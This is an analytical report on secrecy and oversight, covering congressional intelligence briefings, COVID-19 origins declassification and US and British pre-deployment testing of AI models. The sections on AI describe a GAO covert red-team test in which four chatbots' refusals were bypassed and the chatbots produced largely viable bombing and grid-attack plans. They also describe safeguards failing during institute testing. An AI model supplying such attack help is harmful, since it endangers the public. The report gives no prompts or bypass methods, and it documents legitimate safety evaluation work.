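Committees also control access to the files they hold. A representative who wants to see documents held by the House intelligence committee must ask its chair, who consults the senior member of the other party. The chair can refuse, offer a briefing instead, or show her some or all of the documents. The committee decides whether she may take notes or bring a cleared aide, and it may restrict her access at the executive branch's request. The House Armed Services Committee has more generous rules, under which any representative with a need to know is entitled to access.

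Only a few members of Congress hear about the most sensitive operations. For a covert action, in which the government hides its role, the president may limit notice to the "Gang of Eight": the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. By custom, officials tell only the four committee members, known as the "Four Corners", about some other sensitive intelligence activities.

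Congress created the Gang of Eight procedure in 1980, after President Carter did not tell either intelligence committee in advance about a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The sponsors expected the eight leaders to decide when the full committees should hear of an operation, but the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) found nothing in the committees' rules about how the leaders should decide this. Since 2010, the president has had to give written reasons for limiting notice and, within 180 days, either inform the full committees or explain to them why not.

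Supporters of the procedure say it protects dangerous operations while keeping Congress involved. Critics answer that the eight cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with colleagues on their own committees. If the critics are right, these limits make it harder for the members with the best access to evaluate what they hear.

### What a worried member can do

| Option | What it takes | What it costs |
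|---|---|---|
| Question officials in private | A place in the briefing | Officials can answer narrowly, and the public never hears the exchange |
| Withhold money | A majority, usually in both chambers | The member must persuade colleagues who may not know the program exists |
| Change the law | Majorities in both chambers and normally the president's signature | An open debate could reveal the secret, and a closed one gets little public support |
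| Ask for declassification | A request to the agency or the president | The holder chooses what to release and when |
| Use the Senate's disclosure procedure | A vote of the intelligence committee and, if the president objects, of the full Senate | A slow public fight with the president |
| Speak in the chamber or in committee | Only the member's own decision | She is safe from prosecution, but her colleagues can discipline or expel her |

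Congress's control of spending, often described as its strongest power, is a poor way to stop a covert action that only eight of its leaders know about. Congress has no legal power to veto a covert action. The CIA can start one with money from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year, so the eight leaders may be too late to stop it. They could urge the intelligence committees not to refill the fund, but the Congressional Research Service pointed out that they would first have to tell the committees about the operation.

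Congress can also pass a law ordering declassification, as it did in 2023 for intelligence on the origins of COVID-19. Many members who have not seen the files must agree to such a law.

The Senate's disclosure procedure dates from the 1976 resolution that set up its intelligence committee. The committee votes to release the information and notifies the president, who has five days to object. If he objects in writing, the committee can ask the full Senate to decide. The Senate is not known to have used the procedure to release a secret over a president's objection, though the possibility may help a committee bargain.

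A member of Congress can disclose secret information on her own because the Constitution says that nobody may question senators or representatives "in any other place" about a speech or debate in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that he was immune for the reading but not for arranging for a private publisher to print the papers. The immunity also doesn't protect a member from her own chamber, whose ethics committee can investigate her for leaking intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service. Agencies may also tell a committee less if they expect its members to disclose what they learn.

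### The Iraq estimate that few members read

Members of Congress sometimes don't read classified information that is available to them. In early October 2002, days before Congress voted on authorizing war with Iraq, the intelligence agencies delivered a 92-page classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. Any member could read it in a secure room. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary. That count is rough because it came from congressional aides who guarded the document. Members could also have learned some of the estimate's contents in briefings.

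Even the summary recorded important disagreements. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Energy Department specialists, who knew the most about enriching uranium, doubted that the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were meant for that purpose.

Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, read the estimate and asked for a public version, which is one of the milder options in the table. The CIA released a white paper on October 4 that left out the agencies' dissents and sounded more confident than the secret original. Graham voted against the war, but he could not tell voters which objections were missing without disclosing classified information himself.

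Wider reading probably would not have changed the outcome. The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that the underlying intelligence did not support most of the estimate's major judgments. Its staff worked from the raw reports and took about a year to establish this. A senator who spent an afternoon reading all 92 pages of the estimate would have seen more of the dissents but not the raw reports.

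### Rockefeller's sealed letter

In July 2003 officials briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees on a program in which the National Security Agency intercepted some Americans' international communications without warrants. That day Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, sent a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney. He wrote that because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff or a lawyer, he felt unable to fully evaluate the program, much less endorse it. He put a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices.

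The public learned about the letter in December 2005, after The New York Times revealed the program. Senator Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee and had attended the same briefing, said senators had significant tools for influencing the executive branch, and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools".

Roberts was right that Rockefeller could have pressed harder, for example by demanding that the whole committee hear about the program. But Roberts's criticism leaves the complaint about expertise unresolved. The program's legality depended on surveillance law and on technical details of what the agency collected. A senator without help in either subject could ask questions but had little basis for judging the replies. In 2004 the president changed part of the program after senior Justice Department lawyers, who had studied its legal basis in detail, refused to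 approve it. They worked for the branch that ran the program, but they had the training and access that Rockefeller lacked.

Officials later disagreed about whether so few members should have been told. Before his confirmation as director of national intelligence in 2009, Dennis Blair told the Senate committee that the surveillance program was not a covert action, so the executive branch should not have used the Gang of Eight limits to restrict oversight of it (Federation of American Scientists, 2009).

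### Wyden's warning

Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the same committee, understood the government's secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, well but could not describe it in public. In May 2011, as the Senate debated renewing parts of the law, he said that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government had interpreted it. Senator Mark Udall, another committee member, gave a similar warning, but Congress renewed the provisions.

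The government and a surveillance court had secretly interpreted a provision on obtaining "relevant" business records as permission to collect the phone records of nearly everyone in the country. Wyden could say which law was involved and that the secret interpretation differed from the public text, but not how. His statements led journalists and civil-liberties lawyers to sue for the interpretation, but a federal judge let the government keep it secret.

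At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and added, "not wittingly." Wyden knew this was wrong, but he could not correct it in public without revealing the program. Three months later The Guardian published a court order that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, had leaked. Clapper apologized for his answer, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection.

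Wyden's warning in 2011 gave citizens good reason to think that some important interpretation of the law existed and to ask for it. But they could not tell which senators had the better argument, because the dispute was about a text they couldn't read. Wyden had access and was risking his colleagues' trust by speaking, while the committee's leaders had the same access and defended the program as lawful and closely supervised. Wyden had correctly identified the disputed law two years before the leak, which makes his later warnings more credible.

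### A test that needed no briefing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, can sometimes investigate a risk without asking the holder of the secret information for anything. In spring 2026, for an investigation requested by Senator Maggie Hassan, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of the AI chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning attacks. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

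The investigators used two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each, MeriTalk (2026) reported. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, reported that all four chatbots had provided information that could help someone carry out an attack. Each chatbot did so in less than 12 hours. All four had safeguards that activated, including refusals and the removal of information, but investigators got past them with common techniques.

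GAO checked the results through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander who confirmed that an explosive design would work. It called the plans largely viable. They also contained mistakes, such as inaccurate maps and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO modified some checks for safety and did not test every instruction.

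The public report omits the prompts, the methods of bypassing safeguards and the name of the chatbot that produced each result. GAO said that disclosure could help others repeat the tests, which is a strong reason to withhold the prompts. Naming the chatbots would reveal much less, though it could still direct an attacker to the one that had helped with a particular kind of plan. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* quotes Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, describing a "rigorous internal debate" over whether to release the research at all.

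### What the developers disputed

Anthropic, which makes Claude, raised the most important objection, that GAO had not compared people using a chatbot with people using ordinary sources. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much the chatbots helped. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was out of scope. Yet GAO also claims in its report that AI took hours to complete plans that "could have taken weeks or months", as quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). That may be a sensible estimate by experienced investigators, but GAO did not measure it. The agency acknowledged that the details were not novel and that many were already online.

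GAO accepted Anthropic's other points about method, which were that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results did not support a ranking of the four products. These limits matter less for the main finding, because one success is enough to show that someone can get past a safeguard. But four tests cannot show how often an attacker would succeed.

OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what its chatbot, ChatGPT, had supplied from what the investigators had added. According to MeriTalk, the investigators had used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO pointed to its description of methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately given usable information. Readers can't settle the dispute without the transcripts.

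OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies and that the new model refused the prompts behind those three. Three in 325 is under 1 percent, but an attacker can ignore the refusals and keep the few answers that help. Nobody outside the company had verified the rerun.

Google, which makes Gemini, said that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that the paid American accounts GAO used carried less risk than free or foreign ones, and that it adjusted its moderation accordingly. This helps explain the result but does less to excuse it, since an attacker in the United States could also pay for an account.

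### Why the auditor's position is different

In a classified briefing, the holder of the information picks the topic, the documents and the people who explain them. GAO instead chose its own scenarios and saw what a customer would see, so the companies could not prepare a special version or steer investigators toward a favorable example. The companies could respond before publication, and GAO printed their letters in the report, but its findings did not depend on their cooperation.

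Covert testing has its own limits. GAO could not examine unreleased models or the companies' internal safety data. When two companies removed parts of chat histories, the auditors could not tell whether a safeguard had worked or something had malfunctioned. A developer could have explained the removals, but its explanation would have been hard to check. The method also works only for products that outsiders can buy, so GAO could not have used it to examine the National Security Agency's phone-records program.

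GAO withheld the prompts, so it too came to hold secret hazard information. Anthropic told the agency that it could not verify the findings. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, it asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. GAO could confidentially give each developer the transcripts of tests on its own models without telling the public how to repeat them. OpenAI evidently had enough information to rerun the requests to ChatGPT.

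The report contains no recommendations because GAO was reviewing private products rather than a federal agency. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, said one of its first hearings would be on AI safety. FedScoop reported that she is considering legislation to require more rigorous testing. Because the main findings are public, she can question the companies about them in an open hearing, which Wyden could not do with what he knew in 2011. Senators would have less freedom to use results from the classified tests of AI cyber capabilities that the June 2026 executive order created, because they would receive those results under the rules for secret briefings.

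## What did declassification reveal about the COVID-19 origins assessments?

In March 2023 Congress ordered the government to declassify intelligence on whether COVID-19 began at a laboratory in Wuhan, China. US agencies had already reached different conclusions, most of them with little confidence. Releases since then, the latest in November 2026, have shown what several agencies concluded and how confident they were, but much less about why they disagreed.

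### What "low confidence" means

US intelligence analysts describe an uncertain judgment with a likelihood and a confidence level. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the agencies' common standard for analysis, "likely" means a chance of roughly 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. The confidence level describes the information behind the judgment. Confidence is high when analysts have good information from several sources, moderate when the information is credible but not well corroborated, and low when it is scant, fragmentary or of doubtful reliability.

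An estimate and the confidence in it can vary separately. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar coin might put the chance of heads at 50 percent with low confidence, because the coin could be bent. After 1,000 tosses and about 500 heads, they would still put it at 50 percent, but with high confidence.

An agency with low confidence in a laboratory leak still thinks a leak is the better explanation, but its evidence is weak, and one good new report could change its assessment. The Washington Times (2025) described the CIA's evidence as "inconclusive or contradictory".

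The directive bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Public statements on COVID-19 combined the two. For example, four agencies assessed "with low confidence" that the first infection was "most likely" natural. "Most likely" is also not on the directive's scale, so a reader cannot tell whether an agency meant 51 percent or 90 percent.

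### The ninety-day review of 2021

In May 2021 President Biden gave US intelligence agencies 90 days to study the origin of the virus. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them, published the main conclusions on August 27 and a fuller version on October 29. In ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021), the agencies agreed that China had not developed the virus as a weapon and that Chinese officials probably had not known about it before the outbreak. They all considered both a natural origin and a laboratory accident plausible but disagreed about which was more likely.

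Analysts who favored a natural origin noted that earlier coronavirus outbreaks had come from animals, and that many hunters, farmers and traders have frequent contact with animals. They also thought the Wuhan Institute of Virology had acted in early 2020 as if the virus were new to it. The one agency that favored a laboratory accident emphasized that the institute's scientists did risky work on coronaviruses, sometimes without adequate precautions. The scientists also collected samples around the country, which could have brought a virus from a distant region into the city.

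In a two-day exercise that June, analysts compared individual intelligence reports with each hypothesis. Most were consistent with both, and the analysts did not find the others credible. Reports that fit both hypotheses equally well should not change the odds, however many there are. If most of the secret reporting was like that, the agencies' conclusions probably depended heavily on what they already believed about how often outbreaks start in laboratories. Declassifying those reports would not settle the question for outsiders either.

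ODNI attributed the agencies' disagreement largely to differences in how they weighed intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both. It also put the draft through four rounds of outside review. The comments it published were mostly about presentation, such as a request to define technical terms, so the public could not tell whether any reviewer had challenged the reasoning.

### How the positions changed

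ODNI did not name the agencies in 2021. Later disclosures make it possible to fill in some of the names.

| Agency | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Laboratory, moderate confidence | Laboratory | Laboratory, moderate confidence |
| Energy Department | Undecided | Laboratory | Laboratory, low confidence |
| CIA | Undecided | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence |
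| One unnamed agency | Undecided | Undecided | Presumably undecided |
| Four unnamed agencies | Natural, low confidence | Natural | Natural |
| National Intelligence Council | Natural, low confidence | Natural | Natural |

The National Intelligence Council is the group of senior analysts that coordinates joint assessments. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2023 that the Energy Department had changed its view, with low confidence. The counts are consistent with one agency moving from undecided to favoring a laboratory origin in each interval. But because five of the agencies are still anonymous, the undecided one could have switched positions with one of the four that favored a natural origin without outsiders knowing.

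Counting the agencies in the table that agree is a poor way to weigh the evidence, because they share much of their intelligence and read the same scientific papers, so five matching conclusions are not five independent judgments. The Energy Department and the FBI also reached the same conclusion "for different reasons", according to ODNI (2023), which does not give the reasons. Readers therefore can't tell whether the reasons are compatible and strengthen each other, or whether each agency rejected the other's argument, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

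### What the 2023 law ordered and what ODNI published

The Senate passed the COVID-19 Origin Act by unanimous consent on March 1, 2023, and the House passed it 419 to 0 on March 10, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Biden signs bipartisan COVID origins bill*. Biden signed it on March 20. U.S. Congress' *COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023* (2023) gave the director of national intelligence 90 days to declassify "any and all information" on potential links between the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the origin of the virus. This included the institute's work with the Chinese military, its coronavirus research, and details about researchers there who fell ill in autumn 2019. For each sick researcher, Congress asked for the name, role, symptoms, date of onset and any hospital visit.

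The law required the director to send Congress an unclassified report but allowed "redactions only as necessary to protect sources and methods", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *US to declassify COVID-19 origins information*. In his *Statement on Signing the COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023*, Biden reserved a broader power to withhold any information whose disclosure would harm national security.

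ODNI published its report on June 23, five days after the deadline. It wrote a new summary of about ten pages, with a classified annex, instead of releasing redacted versions of the underlying intelligence reports. Readers therefore could not see where information had been left out or how much, as they could have with redacted documents.

ODNI answered in general terms on the first two subjects. It said that scientists linked to the Chinese military had worked with the institute on several viruses, including coronaviruses, but on none known to be a plausible ancestor of the pandemic virus. The institute had also done genetic engineering on coronaviruses, and as of January 2019 it was working on SARS-like viruses in laboratories with a relatively low level of protection. The agencies had no indication that the institute held the pandemic virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak.

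On the third subject, ODNI was much less forthcoming than the law required. It wrote that "several" researchers had been mildly ill and that some had confirmed cases of unrelated illnesses. It had no indication that any had gone to a hospital with symptoms consistent with COVID-19. But it gave no names, roles or dates. The nonprofit newsroom U.S. Right to Know complained in *Report shows U.S. intelligence on the Wuhan Institute of Virology is thin* that ODNI had declined to name the researchers or describe their symptoms. The complaint about symptoms is a little unfair, since ODNI did compare them to those of colds or allergies, though only for the group as a whole.

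ODNI said in its defense that the annex contained information it had to withhold to protect sources and methods, and that this information was consistent with the published assessments. This defense is plausible for the names. If only a few people in Wuhan knew who had been sick, Chinese security officers could use a list of names to work out which medical record or conversation the United States had obtained. A source exposed this way might go to prison, and the agencies would lose any later information from that source.

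The defense is weaker for other omissions. ODNI published confidence levels in 2021 but left them out in 2023, although a rating such as "low" exposes nobody. Congress wanted to limit the director's secrecy, but the director decided what the exception covered.

The report may be thin because ODNI withheld a great deal or because the agencies did not know much, and outside readers cannot tell which.

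### What the memos released in 2026 added

U.S. Right to Know sued for later assessments and received two memos totaling 19 pages in June 2026. A less redacted version followed in November. The memos partly support the second explanation.

The first dates from October 2023, four months after the public report. Hart quotes it at length in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, published in a newsletter that strongly favors the laboratory explanation. The National Intelligence Council had written "No specific action planned" for the first two gaps on its own list of missing evidence. The Department of Homeland Security had no work on the subject under way or planned. The Energy Department reported that it had no authority to collect relevant intelligence and relied on other agencies. The agencies may have reported nothing new about the origin partly because few people were looking.

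The second memo, dated January 17, 2025, records the CIA's change of position. The CIA announced the change on January 25, two days after John Ratcliffe became its director. Ratcliffe had already told Breitbart News that intelligence, science and common sense all pointed to a leak from the Wuhan institute, and that he would get the agency "off the sidelines", according to The Washington Times (2025). A source told NBC News that the change did not come from new intelligence, according to ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025). It was therefore reasonable to suspect that the new director had dictated the conclusion.

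The memo's date counts against that suspicion, because the CIA reached its conclusion while Biden was still president. According to The Washington Times, Biden's national security adviser had ordered the review, and the outgoing CIA director, William Burns, had told analysts to be more decisive. Ratcliffe only published the result. Politics could still have played a part, since by January 17 the analysts knew who their next director was likely to be. But Burns's instruction is enough to explain the change. An analyst who leans slightly toward a laboratory accident can honestly change her answer from "undecided" to "laboratory, low confidence" when she is told to be more decisive.

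In June 2026 the government blacked out the sentence "CIA has low confidence in this judgment" in the memos, although the CIA had announced its low confidence to the press 17 months earlier. It also blacked out the Energy Department's statement that it relied on other agencies for intelligence. The cover letter from ODNI (2026) gives only one ground for the Energy Department's redactions, a classification category for military plans, weapons systems and operations. It is hard to see how the statement fits that category.

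These are clear cases of excessive secrecy, but they don't show that the remaining redactions are unjustified. After the November release, nine of the 19 pages were still completely blacked out. According to the January memo, two agencies also changed their confidence levels "because of new reporting", but neither agency's name is readable. This is probably the most important gap, because some new evidence arrived and the public doesn't know what it was or which origin it supported.

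James Erdman, a CIA officer who spent a year reviewing the records for a group under the director of national intelligence, thinks the government could release more. In 2026 he testified to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, alleging that the CIA had withheld documents that Congress or the president had ordered declassified. Kamb (2026) reported his account in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*. Erdman said the intelligence reports he saw remained readable after redaction, which contradicts ODNI's claim that it can release nothing further. He had access that most of his critics lack, but he was in a bitter dispute with the CIA, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the reports.

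Erdman's most specific charge concerns the 2021 review. He testified that the CIA changed its assessment from a laboratory incident to no consensus between August 12 and 17, days before the review ended, and that no document available to his group explained why. He also complained that the CIA had denied his group information it needed, so the explanation may be in a file he never received. Rational Ground's *646 Covid FOIA Receipts* nevertheless presents the change as one that nobody can explain.

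### A release with a verdict attached

On June 18, 2026, the departing director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released 67 documents under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Anthony Fauci's institute had helped pay for coronavirus research involving the Wuhan laboratory, and Gabbard accused him of manipulating the intelligence assessments and lying to Congress. Fauci has repeatedly denied misleading lawmakers (Çebi Demir, 2026, *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*).

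The released documents do not support Tulsi Gabbard's main claim about them. DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove*, found no intelligence assessment among them that blamed the pandemic on research Fauci had funded. She found that officials had considered him as an outside reviewer of the 2021 assessment but rejected him because he would appear to have a conflict of interest. Much of the collection was never secret. ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) lists published papers, a press release and an NIH blog post, and it gives one email a date more than a month after the release.

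Publication let readers check how others, including Gabbard's critics, had interpreted the files. In July 2021 an official questioned whether analysts should consult the scientists Fauci had recommended. DiResta quotes this as evidence of caution. She does not quote the reply, which Rational Ground prints, that Fauci was "not a policymaker" in this case but an expert who probably knew better than most who the real coronavirus specialists were. Both passages are genuine, and together they show an ordinary disagreement about whether to take advice from someone with both knowledge and a stake. They don't establish that Fauci controlled the result.

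The most substantial new document was a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore, one of the Energy Department's laboratories. Livermore concluded that all the conditions for an accidental release of a laboratory-modified coronavirus had existed at the Wuhan institute, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*. Those conditions could exist for years without an accident, so the finding shows that a leak was possible but gives little evidence about whether one happened. Much of the assessment is still redacted. Erdman complained that the agencies had left it out of their 2020 products and put it only in a classified annex the next year. Readers in 2021 would have learned from a short public reference that government scientists had taken the possibility of a leak seriously from early on.

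Gabbard had the authority to declassify nearly anything, and she chose which documents to release. A holder of secret information can mislead the public by disclosing it selectively as well as by withholding it, and outsiders cannot know what a fair sample of the files would look like.

### Germany and the World Health Organization

In March 2025, Die Zeit and Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that in 2020 Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95 percent. The German government had kept the assessment secret. The figure is far more definite than anything the American agencies published, but it came without the underlying evidence or a public statement of how good that evidence was. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the Germans had a source that the CIA lacked or interpreted similar material more boldly.

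The World Health Organization (WHO) tried an open scientific review. After its 2021 mission to Wuhan drew criticism over a member's conflict of interest, WHO set up a standing advisory group on the origins of new pathogens. In June 2025 the group reported that the available evidence favored a natural spillover from animals, but that it could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident. China had not given the group hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information on animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories.

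The American agencies lacked much of the same material. ODNI wrote in 2021 that they did not have samples from the earliest patients, and that a conclusive answer would most likely require China's cooperation. Even full US declassification might leave the origin unresolved, because the most useful evidence, if it still exists, is in China.

### Evidence, method or politics

Agencies with overlapping evidence can disagree because one has seen something the others have not, because they reason differently, or because someone wants a particular answer. Readers should give more weight to an agency with an extra source and less to one that gave in to pressure. If the agencies only started from different assumptions, outsiders can examine those assumptions themselves.

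The declassified record best supports differences in method as the explanation for the agencies' disagreement. Most reports fitted both hypotheses, ODNI attributed the disagreement to how agencies weighed the evidence, and the CIA changed its answer without new intelligence. The Energy Department is a useful test of this explanation because it relied on other agencies for intelligence and so probably had no secret informant of its own. However, its laboratories may have produced technical analysis that the others lacked or discounted. Evidence also played some part, since two agencies changed their confidence because of new reporting.

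Politics is the hardest to exclude, since both political camps have made stronger claims than the agencies. The White House website has presented a laboratory leak as the "true origins" of COVID-19 since 2025. In November 2026, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya demanded an investigation into who wrote an influential 2020 paper that argued for a natural origin. A Los Angeles Times columnist replied in *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026) that no scientific evidence for a leak had ever emerged. The agencies still call both explanations plausible.

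Much of the information that would help outsiders choose among these causes has little to do with protecting spies. For instance, the State Department has withheld an entire scientific review of a public paper that claimed China had engineered the virus, according to Rational Ground's *A Paper Trail of Trying to Look Under Rocks*. One of the department's staff supplied the review in October 2020. The department cited the legal privilege for internal advice, which protects frank discussion among officials. ODNI publicly rejected the paper's claims in 2021, so the department is withholding a scientist's reasoning about published science.

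Without describing any secret report, agencies could publish how likely they thought each explanation was before they considered those reports, and how much the reports changed their estimates. Alternatively, outsiders with access could compare the agencies' reasoning. The January 2025 memo included a plan for an independent panel of outside experts, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. If the panel could read each agency's full argument, it could tell the public whether the agencies disagreed because of a source or an assumption, even if it could not say how the pandemic began.

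## What do government institutes learn before an AI model is released?

The Government Accountability Office tested four chatbots without needing permission, because anyone could buy access to them. Before an AI model is released, a government that wants to know whether it could help someone break into a power company has to get the model from its developer, and in the United States and Britain the government has to ask for it. Each of these countries has a small public institute for this work, which is known as pre-deployment testing. The institutes can learn a good deal about what a model can do, but much less about the company that built it. The British institute publishes some of its results, while the American one stopped doing so in June 2026.

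### How a test works

The US institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It cannot require developers to provide a model, so testing depends on voluntary agreements with them. According to NIST's May 5, 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the current agreements let the institute evaluate a model before its public release, study it further afterward, and do some of the testing in classified facilities.

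The developer then supplies a copy of the model. According to NIST, this is frequently a version with weaker safeguards than customers will get, or none. If a model refuses to write a working computer virus, the tester can't tell whether it could have written one. The government needs to know what the model can do without safeguards because users can get past them, as GAO did, and a thief who stole the model could remove them. Testing a copy without safeguards doesn't show how hard they are to get past, so the released version needs a separate test.

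In November 2024, for example, the US and British institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its capabilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. They also tested its safeguards, most of which failed against methods that were already public. The 2026 agreements focus on national security.

Testers usually have to work after a developer finishes a model and before its planned release date. A US executive order of June 2026 mentions access for up to 30 days but does not guarantee that much time. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report that analyzes the order, warned that a review could be too short to identify the risks.

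The findings go back to the developer, who can make changes before release but does not have to. Specialists from other agencies may join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the institute convenes. Publishing the findings is optional. According to the Congressional Research Service, the institute's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

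### What a test can miss

If a model breaks into a test network, it can probably break into similar networks elsewhere. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions or stopped too soon. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack in 5 percent of attempts. A tester who runs ten independent attempts has about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries 1,000 times can expect about 50 successes. Short tests therefore raise the share of dangerous models that a reviewer clears.

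A test can also measure the wrong thing. Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, said that older tests checked only an agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight. An agent could pass despite making a huge mistake along the way, which a tester would find only by reading every step.

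Other risks lie in the company. Testing a model does not show how well the developer protects its files from theft, how employees use the model before release, or whether managers overruled the safety staff. The developer may also keep training the model after the test. Unless the institute can check the final version, it has to take the company's word that the changes do not matter. Private evaluators who work inside AI companies can sometimes investigate these matters, but a government tester with only a copy of the model cannot.

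### From two agreements to five

The US institute began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover other leading developers. Under President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main government contact for testing.

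In May 2026 the institute announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. NIST said it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The number is hard to interpret because it seems to include tests done after release as well as before, and because it doesn't distinguish quick checks of a few models from thorough examinations of many. NIST did not list the models or say how often a developer had changed something as a result.

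Developers' own reports allow a rough comparison with Britain. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. This does not prove that the American institute found less, since companies choose what to mention and some US findings may be classified. Transformer also reports that CAISI's technical staff are widely considered among the best in Washington.

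### A secret threshold

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the leading role to the Treasury and the security agencies and listed NIST only among the bodies they should consult. People familiar with the matter said some officials thought the order had assigned a new group work that the institute was already doing (Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal).

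The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the agencies to set a threshold for their classified cyber tests, above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not meet the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model had met the threshold without learning what the threshold was.

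A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government select these partners together, and they may include companies that run critical infrastructure. Partners get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses, and they have no duty to report to the public on its risks. This limited release may be well before the public one, although CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the 30 days only as coming before release.

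The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The order is slightly ambiguous about whether "determination" means the threshold, the verdict on a particular model, or both, but on any reading the NSA makes the final decision. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments. One of its candidates is part of MITRE, the nonprofit that has managed JASON's contract. These centers have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. However, the Pentagon would pick them, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies.

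The federation also points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and wants NIST to publish some. Early access is valuable because a bank that gets a powerful hacking model first can repair its systems before criminals or competitors have the same tool. If outsiders don't know why one bank got access and another did not, they can't tell an honest choice from favoritism.

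### How voluntary is the US system?

The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or approval for releasing a model, but the government has other ways to restrict access to one. In summer 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators complained about both cases in an August 3 letter.

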